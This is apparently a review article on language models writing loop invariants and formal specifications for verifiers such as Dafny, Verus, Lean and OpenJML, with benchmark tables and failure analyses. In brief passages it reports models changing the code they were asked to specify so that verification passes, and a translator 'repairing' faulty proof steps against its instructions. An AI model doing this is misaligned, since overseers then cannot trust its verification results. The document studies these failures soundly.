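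The x = 3 program shows why both queries are necessary. If the model proposes "x is 3", the goal holds under that assumption, because the assumption cuts off every run that enters the loop as soon as x becomes 10. But "x is 3" fails the other query, so the verdict is inconclusive. "x is positive" is a true invariant, but even when the verifier assumes it, it must still find the argument that proves the goal by itself. If the goal were instead "x is not 703", which is false after 100 passes, the model might propose "x is below 1,000". This is not an invariant either, but the runs it allows include the one that breaks the goal. The verifier can therefore find that run, and Quokka correctly reports that the goal is false.

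### How much the models helped

Wei and colleagues took 866 C programs with loops from SV-COMP, a competition for verification tools. The programs average 52 lines, compared with 18 to 25 in the earlier tools' collections. The table gives the results for nine models. An invariant counts as correct if the verifier confirmed it within 1.2 times the time the program had originally needed, so a true invariant that took longer does not count. The last two columns give the number of programs that Quokka solved but UAutomizer on its own did not, under two time limits.

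| Model and year of release | Correct invariants | Extra programs, 60 seconds | Extra programs, 500 seconds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B (2024) | 342 | 5 | 0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B (2024) | 419 | 5 | 0 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 (2025) | 487 | 13 | 1 |
| Qwen2.5-72B (2024) | 500 | 11 | 0 |
| o3 (2025) | 550 | 17 | 1 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 (2025) | 620 | 16 | 1 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 (2025) | 689 | 17 | 1 |
| GPT-5.1 (2025) | 694 | 15 | 1 |
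| GPT-5.2 (2025) | 710 | 21 | 1 |

The best model, GPT-5.2, gave a correct invariant for 82% of the programs but added only 21 solved programs with a 60-second limit and 1 with a 500-second limit. Wei and colleagues conclude that models speed up moderately difficult proofs but struggle with the hardest. Their choice of programs also limited these gains. To measure speed-ups, they concentrated on programs that UAutomizer could solve within the time budget, which left few to add at 500 seconds.

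Lemur's 47 hard programs are a better test of whether models can find invariants that conventional search misses. UAutomizer failed to solve any of them in ten minutes. Quokka with GPT-5.2 solved 24, including 19 within 30 seconds, and Lemur, upgraded to the same model, solved 20.

GPT-5.2's count of correct invariants rose from 710 to 764 when the prompt included two solved examples, and to 756 when it included four. Asking the model to reason step by step lowered the count to 639. Wei and colleagues also had GPT-5.2 generate eight candidates for each program and kept the one that led to the fastest proof. This raised the number of extra programs from 21 to 25 at 60 seconds and from 1 to 3 at 500 seconds. Generating more than eight candidates brought no further gain, partly because the verifier runs competed for the machine's processors and memory. Fine-tuning helped the small Qwen2.5-7B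 only slightly.

On the 866 programs, the older, more elaborate tools did worse than this simple design even when they used GPT-5.2. Lemur and Clause2Inv each added 13 programs at 60 seconds. Wei and colleagues argue that repairing a model's output becomes less useful as the output improves.

A model's score also depends on the verifier. When Wei and colleagues replaced the verifier UAutomizer with ESBMC, GPT-5.2's count of correct invariants fell from 710 to 455. The number of extra programs at 60 seconds rose from 21 to 30, because this number is measured against what ESBMC can do alone.

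### Fifty timeouts examined by hand

Most of the failures were timeouts, in which the verifier neither confirmed nor refuted something before the limit. Wei and colleagues read through 50 of them, chosen at random:

| What the model had proposed | Cases |
|---|---|
| The program's own assertion, repeated | 19 |
| Nearly the same as the assertion | 4 |
| A trivial condition, such as a simple bound | 9 |
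| A false condition | 7 |
| A correct invariant, but the program's assertion was false | 6 |
| A strong invariant that the verifier still could not use in time | 5 |

Only 7 of the 50 invariants were false. The most common fault was restating the assertion to be proved, which doesn't break the problem into easier parts. In one such case, x and y start at 0, and each pass of the loop adds 1 to y and then adds the new y to x. The assertion is y² − 2x + y = 0, and the model proposed x = y(y + 1)/2, which is the same equation rearranged.

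That may not have been the model's failure, because the assertion in this program is already inductive. After one more pass, its left side is (y + 1)² − 2(x + y + 1) + (y + 1), which simplifies to y² − 2x + y, the value before the pass. The proof therefore needs no further invariant, only algebra that the verifier did not finish in time. In another program, the model proposed that c equals y. Both variables start at 0 and gain 1 on every pass, so the condition is true and easy to prove by hand. The verifier still timed out on it, in a program whose assertion contains sixth powers. Quokka's scores therefore understate what the models worked out, though the 50 cases are too few to show by how much.

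### Repairing a wrong invariant

Akhond, Chakraborty and Uddin (2025), in *LLM For Loop Invariant Generation and Fixing*, tested how well models use information from a failed check to try again. They used 210 problems for which earlier work had found an invariant. A problem counted as solved if at least one of 50 answers passed the check. GPT-4o, a model from 2024, solved 40% with a plain prompt, 49% with instructions about invariants, and 76% with solved examples of similar problems. Combining instructions with examples gave the highest figure, 78%, but this excludes the 53% of prompts that exceeded the model's length limit.

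The examples may have given away some of the answers, since Akhond and colleagues took them from the same collection as the problems. In the one match they print in full, the example has the same starting values and loop as the problem. Its goal is "y < 1024 or x = 0", and the problem's is "y < 1024 or x ≠ 1". The first goal implies the second, so any invariant that solves the example also solves the problem.

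Dividing the work did not help. Akhond and colleagues asked GPT-4o separately for conditions that hold at the start, that each pass of the loop preserves, and that imply the goal. It succeeded on 45% of the problems for the first request, 15% for the second and 40% for the third. It answered all three correctly for 26 problems, but when asked to combine those answers into one invariant, it succeeded on only 15 of the 26. This fits the task, since many conditions meet one of the requirements and the difficulty is finding one that meets all three.

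Models were worse at repairing invariants than at generating them. Akhond and colleagues collected 420 wrong invariants and returned each one to the model that had written it. GPT-4o fixed 6% after seeing the verifier's error message, and 16% when the message included the variable values that caused the failure. Some of these fixes only removed a stray word that had kept the verifier from reading the answer. In one case, the invariant failed for n = −1. The model patched it for that value, and the new version failed for n = −2. After several such patches, the model returned to an earlier wrong answer and started again.

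Li, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Guiding LLM-based Loop Invariant Synthesis via Feedback on Local Reasoning Errors*, tried a more informative kind of feedback with a tool called LORIS. Instead of reporting only that an invariant failed, LORIS looks for the mistake in the model's reasoning. Their example is a walk of m random steps, where m is positive:

```
a = 0
for j = 1 to m:
    add 1 to a, or subtract 1 from a
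check that a lies between −m and m
```

The model proposed three invariants: a lies between −(j − 1) and j − 1, j is at least 1, and m is positive. All three are true but too weak. When the loop ends, j is guaranteed only to be greater than m, so the invariants allow j to be m + 5 and a to be m + 4.

LORIS then prompted the model to prove in words that its invariants implied the goal. The model wrote that j equals m + 1 when the loop ends. A separate session translated this step into the formula "if j > m, then j = m + 1", and a solver found the formula invalid. After LORIS pointed out this step, the model added the missing invariant, that j is at most m + 1, and the proof succeeded. A vaguer message, that the invariants were correct but insufficient, had led the model to replace its first invariant with the goal itself. The goal fails as an invariant because a could be m, and the next pass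 might make it m + 1.

With GPT-4.1 (2025), LORIS solved 445 of 460 single-loop C programs (96.7%) at least once in five runs. Li and colleagues report a success rate of 93.1%, which is the share of all 2,300 runs that succeeded. With the same model and the same limits on time and text, LaM4Inv solved 414 of the programs and Clause2Inv solved 409. On a separate set of 50 programs with nonlinear arithmetic, such as products of variables, LORIS with GPT-4.1 solved 45, compared with 25 for LaM4Inv and 42 for Clause2Inv.

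The feedback clearly helped. For 140 of the 445 programs, GPT-4.1 failed on its first attempt in all five runs and succeeded only after one or more rounds of feedback. But the three tools differ in several ways, so comparing them does not isolate the benefit of pinpointing the faulty step. The translation into formulas was also imperfect. Li and colleagues checked 108 translated steps by hand and found 90 faithful.

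The remaining failures resemble those that Akhond and colleagues found. One program needed an invariant that treated two cases separately, depending on a flag. The model's invariant covered both cases but did not mention the flag, so the verifier could not show that each pass of the loop preserved it. The model then either deleted the invariant or weakened it to a statement about divisibility by 4, which each pass preserved but which no longer implied the goal. In another program, the model wrongly assumed that a branch could run, and correcting single steps of its reasoning did not lead it to question that assumption.

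### Building an invariant piece by piece

Some invariants are easier to find in stages. Suppose x and y both start at 0, and each pass through a loop adds x to y and then adds 1 to x. The condition "y is not negative" is always true but not inductive, because it allows x to be −5, in which case the next pass could make y negative. Once we have proved that x is never negative, we can assume it, and each pass then preserves the condition on y.

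*LimICE* (Fan, Yu and colleagues, 2026) presents a tool built on this idea. The language model suggests simple conditions, and a search combines them into a candidate lemma. The lemma must hold at the start, and each pass must preserve it given the lemmas already proved. It only has to exclude at least one of the states that would violate the goal, because the tool then looks for another lemma to exclude the rest. If the model's suggestions run out, the tool switches to an older learning method that uses no language model.

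LimICE solved 349 of 367 problems with linear arithmetic, in 15.2 seconds on average, and 47 of 50 nonlinear ones. With a small Qwen model (7 billion parameters), it solved 326 of the linear problems but only 32 of the nonlinear ones. This suggests that much of the success on linear problems comes from the search and the solver, and that the quality of the model matters more when the invariant involves products or powers. Good results on small linear programs are therefore weak evidence of the model's own ability to find invariants.

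### Several loops, and pointers

Most of these tests use unusually simple programs. The collections for LaM4Inv and Clause2Inv contain no programs with arrays, pointers or more than one loop, and LORIS accepts only programs with one loop and one function. Quokka's programs are more varied, but the model has to supply only one invariant, at one place in the program. If a program has three loops that each need an invariant, UAutomizer has to find the other two.

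Wei and colleagues found 353 programs that Quokka solved and Lemur did not, and 129 of these had more than one loop. They suspect that Lemur has too many possible combinations of places and invariants to search through. The count of 129 does not establish this by itself, because it also depends on how many of the 866 programs have more than one loop.

Pointers raise a different difficulty, since an invariant may have to describe the shape of a structure in memory. To prove that a loop reverses a linked list, for example, one has to state that the reversed part and the remaining part share no elements and together contain everything in the original list. Inequalities between numbers cannot express this. In 2024, Liu and colleagues published LIG-MM, a benchmark of programs that manipulate memory.

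### Filling in the proofs of whole programs

Other benchmarks use languages designed for verification. In Dafny and in Verus, a verifier for Rust, the programmer writes the specification and the invariants into the code. The model usually gets a verified program with the invariants and other hints removed, and must put them back.

*Curriculum proof repair with learned counterexamples* (2026) gives binary search in Verus as an example. The program finds where a target number belongs in a sorted list by narrowing the search to the part between `low` and `high`. The main invariants are that every number before `low` is smaller than the target and every number after `high` is larger. When `low` passes `high`, no numbers are left to search, and the two invariants determine the position. The proof also needs several more routine invariants, for example that `low` never exceeds the length of the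 list.

A true and strong invariant may not be enough, because the verifier may need an added assertion to use it. *DafnyPro* (Banerjee, Bouissou and Zetzsche, 2026) shows a program that checks whether a value occurs exactly once in an array. The failed attempt includes the natural invariant, that the counter equals the number of occurrences so far, but Dafny could not verify the program. The version that Dafny accepts asserts that the part of the array up to its full length is the whole array. This is obvious to a person, but the verifier does not always apply such facts automatically.

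*DafnyBench* (Loughridge and colleagues, 2024) is the best-known collection for Dafny, with 782 programs. According to *DafnyPro*, 600 of them contain loops and the average length is 53 lines. Claude 3 Opus had the best score in June 2024, 68%. Bursuc, Ehrenborg and colleagues (2025), in *A benchmark for vericoding*, reran the test with newer models, and Claude Opus 4.1 solved 89%. They also report that 96.8% of the programs were solved by at least one of several models. *Formal Disco* (2026) reports a lower figure, 61.6%, for the newer Claude Opus 4.5 at filling in annotations, with one attempt per program. These scores do not form a single trend because the tests had different rules for retrying.

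Bursuc and colleagues also built a harder test, in which the model receives only the specification and must write both the program and its proof. The model gets five attempts on most tasks and sees the verifier's error messages between attempts. Claude Opus 4.1 did best in Dafny, solving 67.5% of the tasks, and GPT-5 did best in Verus (30.9%) and Lean (17.9%). The better-known figures of 82%, 44% and 27% are the shares of tasks solved by at least one of nine models.

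Bursuc and colleagues suggest reasons why results differed between the languages. Dafny's integers have no upper limit, whereas Verus programs use Rust's fixed-size integers, so their proofs must also rule out overflow. In Lean, people normally watch the state of the proof as they write, but the models received it only five times per task. The models wrote the programs easily but had more trouble adding the invariants and other proof steps.

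*Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* (Tan, 2026) improved the Lean results without changing the model. Tan's system splits a proof into subgoals, attempts each one, and revises those that fail. This raised the success rate from 46.2% to 69.2% on a small pilot set. Preliminary results were weak on a new benchmark that Tan made from a cryptography library used in the messaging app Signal.

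### Results with the models of late 2026

These scores rose steeply in 2026. VeriContest, published in May, contains about a thousand programming-contest problems in Rust, each with a specification and a Verus proof. Given the program and the specification, GPT-5.5 produced an acceptable Verus proof for 13.95% of the problems on its first attempt, the best result among the ten models tested.

In October, Serbanuta, Xu and colleagues (2026) reported in *Solving VeriContest with a Lean-Backed Rust Verifier* that Claude Opus 5.5 had solved all 1,007 VeriContest problems. The researchers work for Asymptotic, which makes the verifier. It translates the Rust programs and their specifications into Lean, and the problems became 1,325 theorems. Three agents working in parallel proved the theorems in about 35 hours, at a median cost of $1.20 per proof. The agents could not alter the programs or the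 theorems.

The two results are not directly comparable, because GPT-5.5 had one attempt at a Verus proof, while Opus 5.5 could submit up to 40 Lean proofs for each theorem and test drafts without limit. Even so, Lean accepted 71% of the proofs at the first submission. Two further experiments by Serbanuta and colleagues help separate the causes. They ran the benchmark's own Verus procedure with Opus 5.5 on the 50 problems with the longest reference proofs, and it failed on only one, so the switch to Lean does not explain the whole improvement. They also gave nine models the same ten theorems and the same tools. Claude Haiku 4.5, from 2025, proved none in 43 attempts at various settings. Its successor, Haiku 5.5, proved all ten at every setting except the lowest, where it proved eight. The better tools did not help the older model, which means much of the progress came from the models.

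The table brings together the main results for single models.

| Benchmark | What the model receives | Model and year of release | Solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| *DafnyBench* | Program and specification | Claude 3 Opus (2024) | 68% |
| *DafnyBench* | Program and specification | Claude Opus 4.1 (2025) | 89% |
| Vericoding, Dafny | Specification | Claude Opus 4.1 (2025) | 67.5% |
| Vericoding, Verus | Specification | GPT-5 (2025) | 30.9% |
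| Vericoding, Lean | Specification | GPT-5 (2025) | 17.9% |
| VeriContest, Verus, one attempt | Program and specification | GPT-5.5 (2026) | 13.95% |
| VeriContest, Lean, repeated checks | Program and specification | Claude Opus 5.5 (2026) | 100% |

Contest problems are short and self-contained, unlike most software that people want to verify. VeruSAGE-Bench has 849 proof tasks from eight open-source projects, and Claude Opus 4.5 solved 93.9% of them. But *SeVerus* (Silva, Afonso and colleagues, 2026) points out that each task comes with the lemmas (intermediate results) that its proof needs. In a new project, someone would have to find these first.

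They therefore built a benchmark that turns a finished proof into a series of levels, with less help at higher levels. At the lowest level, the model must prove one lemma whose statement it can see. At higher levels, the benchmark removes more proofs, and then the lemma statements too. At the top level, the model has only the target and its specification, without the loop invariants or lemmas. One example is a short function that checks whether a list is sorted and contains no number more than twice. Its original proof uses 17 lemmas, which yield 24 levels.

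Silva and colleagues tested GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, both from 2026, and in one experiment Claude Sonnet 4.6. All three succeeded less often and cost more when they had less help. Even so, the strongest agent solved 52 of 60 targets at the top level, with a budget of $5 per attempt. When GPT-6 Sol succeeded, it rarely rediscovered the missing lemmas and usually divided the proof up in its own way. This is good evidence that current models can invent the intermediate steps of a proof, not just complete someone else's plan.

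The same agent could reliably solve only 35% of the levels. This figure is much lower because, in Silva and colleagues' count, a target with more lemmas has more levels and so counts for more, and the failures were concentrated in these long proofs. A single target accounts for 894 of the 2,784 levels in the sample. Together, the two figures suggest that the agent could handle most targets but not the few that rest on a very large body of earlier results.

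### What the specification gives away

The supplied property can also make the invariant easier to find. One VeriContest problem asks for a program that reverses the digits of a number. The program moves digits one at a time from `cur` to `res`:

```
cur:   123    12     1      0
res:     0     3    32    321
```

Opus 5.5's central invariant was that completing the reversal from the current values of `cur` and `res` always gives the right answer. The benchmark's own Verus proof, which the agent had not been shown, uses essentially the same invariant. But the specification defines the right answer through a helper function that takes the remaining digits and the digits reversed so far, and does the same arithmetic as the loop. To state the invariant, the model only had to apply this function to `cur` and `res`. The goal "x is not 700" gives no such help, since it mentions neither the number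 7 nor remainders.

*DafnyBench* likewise includes programs whose specifications closely echo the code, which makes the proof easier but less valuable as a check.

Other specifications require too little. Bursuc and colleagues inspected a random sample of successful answers from their benchmark and judged about 9% of the specifications to be too weak and another 15% to be poor translations from another language. When a weak Dafny specification allowed a trivial program, the models wrote one.

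## Benchmarks where the model must state the property itself

A verifier can mark every answer when the benchmark supplies the property, but when the model has to write the property, the verifier can confirm only that the code meets it, not that it is the right property. Writing the right property matters more for oversight than working from a supplied one, because a person who reads an AI's specification instead of its code learns only what the specification covers. *claimcheck* (Amster, Baker and colleagues, 2026) uses 182 Dafny contracts (a contract is a function's stated preconditions and postconditions) that all pass verification but do not match the plain-English requirements beside them.

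### What a specification accepts and what it rejects

A good specification accepts correct behaviour and rejects wrong behaviour, and researchers usually measure the two separately. The names for these measures vary. Lahiri uses "soundness" for what Agarwal, Neamtu and colleagues (2026) call "completeness" in *Verus-SpecGym*, and vice versa.

Amster and colleagues give the example of a sorting routine whose specification requires only that the output be in order. A program that ignores its input and returns an empty list satisfies this specification, since nothing in an empty list is out of order. For the input [2, 1, 2], the correct output is [1, 2, 2]. All four specifications in the table accept this output, but they differ in which wrong outputs they accept.

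| Wrong output | In order | In order, same length as the input | In order, same set of values | In order, each value as often as in the input |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| [ ] | accepts | rejects | rejects | rejects |
| [1, 2] | accepts | rejects | accepts | rejects |
| [1, 1, 2] | accepts | accepts | accepts | rejects |
| [0, 0, 0] | accepts | accepts | rejects | rejects |
| [2, 1, 2] | rejects | rejects | rejects | rejects |
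| Rejected | 1 of 5 | 3 of 5 | 3 of 5 | 5 of 5 |

Even a specification that required the same length and the same set of values would accept [1, 1, 2]. Class invariants can be weak in the same way. If a class keeps a sorted list, the invariant "the elements are in order" still holds when the insert operation discards the new element.

A specification can also be too strong. For example, a specification for sorting that requires each number to be larger than the one before rejects [1, 2, 2]. A verifier reveals this mistake, because a correct sorting routine fails to verify. But it does not reveal an overly strong precondition, which is an assumption a function makes about its input, because excluding valid inputs gives the verifier less to prove.

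The wrong behaviour for these tests usually comes from *mutants*, which are copies with a small planted fault. A tool can make them by changing the output, as in the table, or the program, for example by replacing a plus with a minus. A specification "kills" a mutant if it detects the fault. A perfect score may be impossible because some changes don't affect the program's behaviour. For example, Sun and colleagues point out that replacing `n = 0` with `n &= 0` still sets n to zero.

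A single mutant score can also fail to show what is wrong with a specification. *Spec-Harness* (Misu, Lopes and colleagues, 2026) describes a Java method that swaps the case of a letter and returns any other character unchanged. A language model wrote a specification for it with two faults. The precondition excludes characters such as "+", which the method handles correctly. The postcondition requires only that a lower-case letter become some upper-case letter, so it allows "a" to become "Q". OpenJML, a verifier for Java, accepted this specification. The specification killed 36% of the method's 33 mutants, compared with 9% for an empty specification and 94% for an exact one. Correcting the precondition raised the score only to 39%.

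### Class invariants for working code

In 2024, Endres and colleagues had language models write postconditions from natural-language descriptions. According to Lahiri, these caught one in eight bugs in Defects4J, a collection of hundreds of real bugs from large Java projects. Daikon, the older tool that infers conditions from test runs, had missed some of the bugs they caught.

Sun and colleagues asked GPT-4o for class invariants of nine standard C++ data structures, such as a queue, a hash table and a self-balancing tree. Eight answers for each structure gave about 25 different proposed invariants, and on average 77% of these passed the structure's unit tests, which the model had not seen. The model then also wrote tests that call the structure's operations in valid sequences but contain no expected results. The researchers' tool, ClassInvGen, checks each proposed invariant while these tests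 run. If an invariant fails, the tool sends it back to the model for repair, and discards it if the repaired version also fails. The remaining invariants, about 22 for each structure, all passed the unit tests, and the researchers judged them correct after reading them.

The unit tests alone failed to kill 1,057 mutants. Adding the invariants killed 118 of these, or 11.2%. The share ranged from 0% for the self-balancing tree to 33% for the vector (a resizable array). One of the 118 mutants changed the hash table's load factor, which limits how full the table may get, from 0.75 to −0.75, violating the invariant that the load factor is positive.

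Daikon did much worse on the same structures. It found 40 correct invariants, but 27 of them were only that a pointer was not null and never changed. It also produced seven incorrect invariants, such as that a vector's elements are always sorted, which held only because the tests happened to add them in increasing order.

Sun and colleagues also tried seven classes from the theorem prover Z3. For the largest, with 1,635 lines, the model produced 56 invariants. One of Z3's main authors judged 11 distinct ones correct and useful, including the two that the developers had written, which the model had not seen. The other nine were new, but a reviewer would have had to read all 56 to find them. Of the rest, five were correct but of limited use, 16 were correct but useless, two were wrong, and the others were repeats.

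Sun and colleagues corrected a few bugs in the nine data structures before the experiment, then treated the code as the ground truth. Their results therefore show how well a model can describe working code. When people oversee AI-written software, the code may be wrong, and an invariant inferred from it may include the bug.

### When the code may be wrong

In *Are LLM-Generated Formal Specifications Faithful to Their Requirements?*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested models on 500 programming-contest problems and 1,403 C programs that people had written to solve them. Of these programs, 500 were correct and 903 gave wrong answers. Each model received a problem and one program, with no hint about whether the program was correct, and wrote a specification that included any loop invariants. The verifier Frama-C then checked the program against the specification. A wrong program should fail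 this check if the specification is faithful, so a successful verification may mean that the specification is unfaithful.

On the correct programs, the three models' specifications verified in 22.7% of cases when the models were given only the code, and in 18.5% when they were also given the requirement. One problem asks for the number of cells in a diamond of order *n*, and a correct program returns 2n(n − 1) + 1. When GPT-5.5 was given only the code, it repeated this formula as the postcondition, which Frama-C proved immediately. When it was also given the requirement, it described how the diamond grows, starting from one cell and gaining 4(n − 1) cells at each order *n*. This is closer to what the problem asks, but Frama-C could not prove that it agrees with the code's formula, which requires induction. The first specification verified because it copied the code, and a copy of a wrong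 formula would have verified too.

The table shows the results for the 903 wrong programs.

| Specification for a wrong program | GPT-5.5 | GPT-5.4 mini | DeepSeek V4 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not valid in the specification language | 176 | 413 | 390 |
| Program fails; specification is faithful | 235 | 222 | 219 |
| Program fails; specification is also wrong | 156 | 103 | 109 |
| Program passes; specification copies the mistake | 27 | 48 | 36 |
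| Program passes; specification is too weak | 6 | 35 | 33 |
| Unclear | 303 | 82 | 116 |

Each model wrote a faithful specification for about a quarter of the wrong programs. GPT-5.5 may have done better, because many of its specifications were too complex to classify. Wang and colleagues classified the specifications by running them on up to 40 test cases, and this method agreed only moderately with human judgement on a sample of 150. They turned off the models' thinking modes, which probably lowered the scores.

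A wrong program passed in 185 cases across the three models, and these are the dangerous cases. In 111 of them the specification had copied the program's mistake, and in the other 74 it was too weak. How strongly a pass indicates that a program is correct depends on which model wrote the specification. With GPT-5.5's specifications, 25% of the correct programs passed but only 4% of the wrong ones, so a pass was fairly good evidence of correctness. With GPT-5.4 mini's, the figures were 15% and 9%, so a pass was only weak evidence.

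GPT-5.5 understood the problems better than these figures suggest. Wang and colleagues also tested it with HoarePrompt, in which the model reasons about a program's states in ordinary language. On a subset of 557 programs, it accepted 87.5% of the correct ones and only 6.4% of the wrong ones. Much of the difficulty is therefore in writing the requirement in a form a verifier can use. However, HoarePrompt's verdict is only a model's judgment, and the method produces no statement that a tool could recheck after the program changes.

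### Verified specifications that require very little

Misu and colleagues collected 14,936 Java specifications that OpenJML had accepted. Six language models wrote most of them, and the older tools Daikon and Houdini produced the rest. Of these specifications, 22.7% had no postcondition. More than half of those outputs were just the program with no specification, so OpenJML had nothing to refute. In another 5.6%, the model had changed the code.

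Misu and colleagues built Spec-Harness to measure the quality of the rest. It replaces the body of a method with one fixed input and one fixed output. OpenJML then tries to prove that the specification accepts this pair and, separately, that the specification rejects it. If neither proof succeeds, the case doesn't count. Each method has five correct input-output pairs, and each pair has up to five wrong outputs, such as the correct number plus 1. Spec-Harness tests preconditions in a similar way, using valid inputs and inputs that make the method fail. The four resulting scores show whether the precondition or the postcondition is at fault and whether it is too strong or too weak.

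Only 35.6% of the verified specifications accepted at least three-quarters of the correct outputs and rejected at least three-quarters of the wrong ones. This is a rough estimate, since the test agreed with two human raters on 67 of 100 specifications. Most of the models were also old, such as GPT-4o.

Houdini had the highest verification rate of the tools, 94% on the smaller of two benchmarks, but it was the worst of them, giving an adequate specification for only 2% of the methods. Houdini discards only conditions that the verifier refutes, and a verifier never refutes a precondition, so contradictory preconditions accumulate. In 91% of Houdini's verified specifications that had a postcondition, no valid input could satisfy the preconditions, so the specification was vacuous.

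### Working from the requirement alone

Agarwal and colleagues gave models 581 problems from the contest site Codeforces and asked for specifications in Verus, a verifier for Rust. The models saw no code, so they couldn't copy its mistakes. They could run Verus on a few examples and revise their drafts. The final tests included "hacks", inputs that contestants had designed to break each other's programs. Agarwal and colleagues extended Verus to run a specification on such cases directly, without a proof.

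One example is a search for the leftmost 20 in the list [10, 20, 20, 20, 30]. The right answer is position 1, counting from zero. A specification that requires only that the position hold a 20 also accepts position 3. A precondition that requires each number to be larger than the one before it excludes this valid list.

| Model | Accepted every valid input and correct output | Also rejected every invalid input and wrong output |
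|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 82.4% | 77.8% |
| GPT-5.3 Codex | 76.6% | 57.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 58.7% | 51.1% |

Three models with downloadable weights scored between 21.5% and 25.5% on the full test. GPT-5.3 Codex's 19-point drop shows how much a benchmark can overstate a model's ability if it tests only correct examples. The same model could often solve problems that it could not specify. Agarwal and colleagues examined 187 problems for which it had written a faulty specification and found that it had solved 153 of them correctly in Python.

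In *How Powerful Are LLMs in Generating Formal Program Specifications?*, Yang, Li and colleagues (2026) asked six models from 2024 and 2025 to write formal specifications for the 164 short tasks in the HumanEval benchmark, using the language of the proof assistant Rocq. A specification passed if Gemini 3 Pro Preview could prove that the specification accepted every correct example but could not prove that it accepted any of ten wrong ones. Gemini 3 Pro Preview also wrote the best specifications, which passed on 46 tasks (28%).

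That low figure reflects failed proofs more than bad specifications. Human experts had written and reviewed specifications for all 164 tasks, but Gemini could prove that these accepted every correct example for only 50 tasks. Yang and colleagues found that the models' first obstacle was Rocq's syntax, since even the best model's specifications failed to compile for 36 tasks. Every specification that accepted all the correct examples also passed the test on the wrong ones, so they conclude that models seldom write over-permissive specifications for such simple tasks. But their test was lenient, because it attempted a proof only if the model first judged that the specification accepted the wrong example. Agarwal and colleagues used harder problems and ran the specifications on every wrong example, so their finding that models' specifications often accept too much is more convincing.

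### Mathematical statements

Researchers have also closely studied the errors models make when translating mathematical statements into Lean. The results apply only partly to programs because a theorem, unlike a program, has no outputs to compare with the right answers.

*The Faithfulness Gap* (2026) shows how a small change can make a theorem trivial. Its example is the theorem that every continuous function on a compact set, such as the interval from 0 to 1, attains its maximum. The faithful version requires a single point x such that f(y) ≤ f(x) for every y in the set. Reversing the order, so that for every y there must be some x with f(y) ≤ f(x), makes the statement trivially true, since x can be y itself. Another version omits the requirement that the set contain at least one point, and is false. All three compile, and a prover can prove both the faithful version and the trivial one.

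*Beyond Compilation* (Zhang, Gallardo Candela and colleagues, 2026) measured how often Lean translations compile but misstate the original. Its agent, built on GPT-5.2, could search Lean's library and see the compiler's messages. Given 227 statements from university textbooks, the agent produced Lean that compiled for 87.2% of them, but two judge models accepted only 57.7% of the 227 as faithful. Human reviewers read all 67 compiling translations that the judges rejected and confirmed that 54 were wrong, which is 23.8% of all the statements. Compiler feedback greatly increased the number of translations that compiled, but nearly half of the additional ones failed the faithfulness check.

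Newer models make far fewer of these errors. With one attempt per statement, GPT-5.2, acting as the judge, accepted 83% of the statements from each of GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, but only 21% of its own. A further review found real errors in only 4 of the 54 translations that GPT-5.2 had rejected from the two newer models. Claude Opus 5.5 was one of the reviewers, which weakens this result, though the same procedure had agreed well with human reviewers on earlier translations.

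Nearly all the textbook statements are true, but a person overseeing an AI mainly needs false claims to stay false when translated. *FaithformBench* (Cornish, Ghinassi and colleagues, 2026) tests this with 12,784 steps from mathematical solutions and versions of them altered to be invalid. If a prover can prove the translation of an invalid step, the translator has made a "silent correction". All four models fine-tuned for translation into Lean did this often, and those that were better at translating valid steps silently corrected more errors. Four general-purpose models, including Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.2, did it much less often. The true rates may be higher for all eight models, because the prover fails to prove some true statements.

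*LeanSide* (2026) shows one way this happens. The system translates students' proofs into Lean to check them, and experts found that it misrepresented 18 of 1,038 correct steps but 22 of 117 incorrect ones. In 12 cases the student made a small slip, such as multiplying matrices whose dimensions do not match. Lean would not compile the faulty step, so the system repaired it until it compiled, despite instructions to preserve the student's meaning. A program specification could lose its meaning in the same way if an agent keeps revising it until the code verifies.

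### Models as judges

A second model could compare each specification with the requirement, but model judges miss many faults. Agarwal and colleagues had GPT-5.3 Codex judge its own specifications. It approved 49 (about a quarter) of the 191 that compiled but failed at least one test.

Amster and colleagues tested judges on 3,234 pairs of a requirement and a formal text. The formal text was a Dafny contract in 362 pairs and a mathematical statement in the rest. A third of the formal texts were rewrites that preserved the meaning, so that a judge could not succeed just by noticing edits. On the Dafny contracts, Claude Sonnet 4.6 rejected 20% of the faithful ones. It also missed a quarter of the mismatches created by altering the requirement.

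They attribute some of these misses to the judge's expectations, since a model that has seen a request to sort a list tends to read the specification as being about sorting. Their tool, claimcheck, therefore has one model translate the specification into English without seeing the requirement, and a second model compare that translation with the requirement. In one case, the requirement was to remove the front element of an array, and the contract had the right structure but one wrong index. The first model described the contract as returning all elements except the last, and the second model spotted the contradiction.

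On the Dafny contracts, this raised the judge's score from 84.0% to 93.1%. The score averages the share of faithful contracts accepted and the share of faulty ones rejected. About half of the gain did not need the translation step, since a single judge reached 88.9% when its prompt listed harmless rewrites and typical faults. Hiding the requirement from the translator raised the share of faulty specifications the judge caught by 6 to 9 percentage points across the four formal languages.

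The benefit disappears with a stronger judge. Gemini 3.7 Flash scored 95.6% on the Dafny contracts with the list alone and 95.3% with a version of claimcheck. Judges are improving, but these contracts come from textbook programs and are only a few lines long. Specifications for larger programs have more places where a judge can miss a fault.

Adding a second judge may not help much either. In Zhang and colleagues' study of mathematical statements, Gemini 2.5 Pro accepted 98.7% of the translations that GPT-5.2 had accepted. In two samples, human reviewers confirmed that about 96% of the translations accepted by both models were correct, but most of that reliability came from GPT-5.2 alone.

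### Better prompts, more drafts and generated tests

The models might have done better in these experiments with different prompts. Misu and colleagues tested this with an automatic method that rewrites prompts in response to the verifier's error messages. On one benchmark, this raised the share of specifications that verified from 39.8% to 46.6% for the weakest prompt, but no rewritten prompt beat the best human-written one. The verifier's messages also don't show when a specification that already passes is too weak.

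Wang and colleagues tried to keep the model from copying the code by having it work out what the program should do from the requirement alone before seeing the code. This made almost no difference on the wrong programs. They then added rounds of revision, which a judge model could end even if verification had failed. Across the three models, the share of wrong programs with a faithful specification rose from 25.0% with the basic prompt to 29.5%. But for GPT-5.5, the later rounds of revision did slightly more harm than good. When a program failed verification, the model had to determine whether the program or the specification was wrong, and it often could not.

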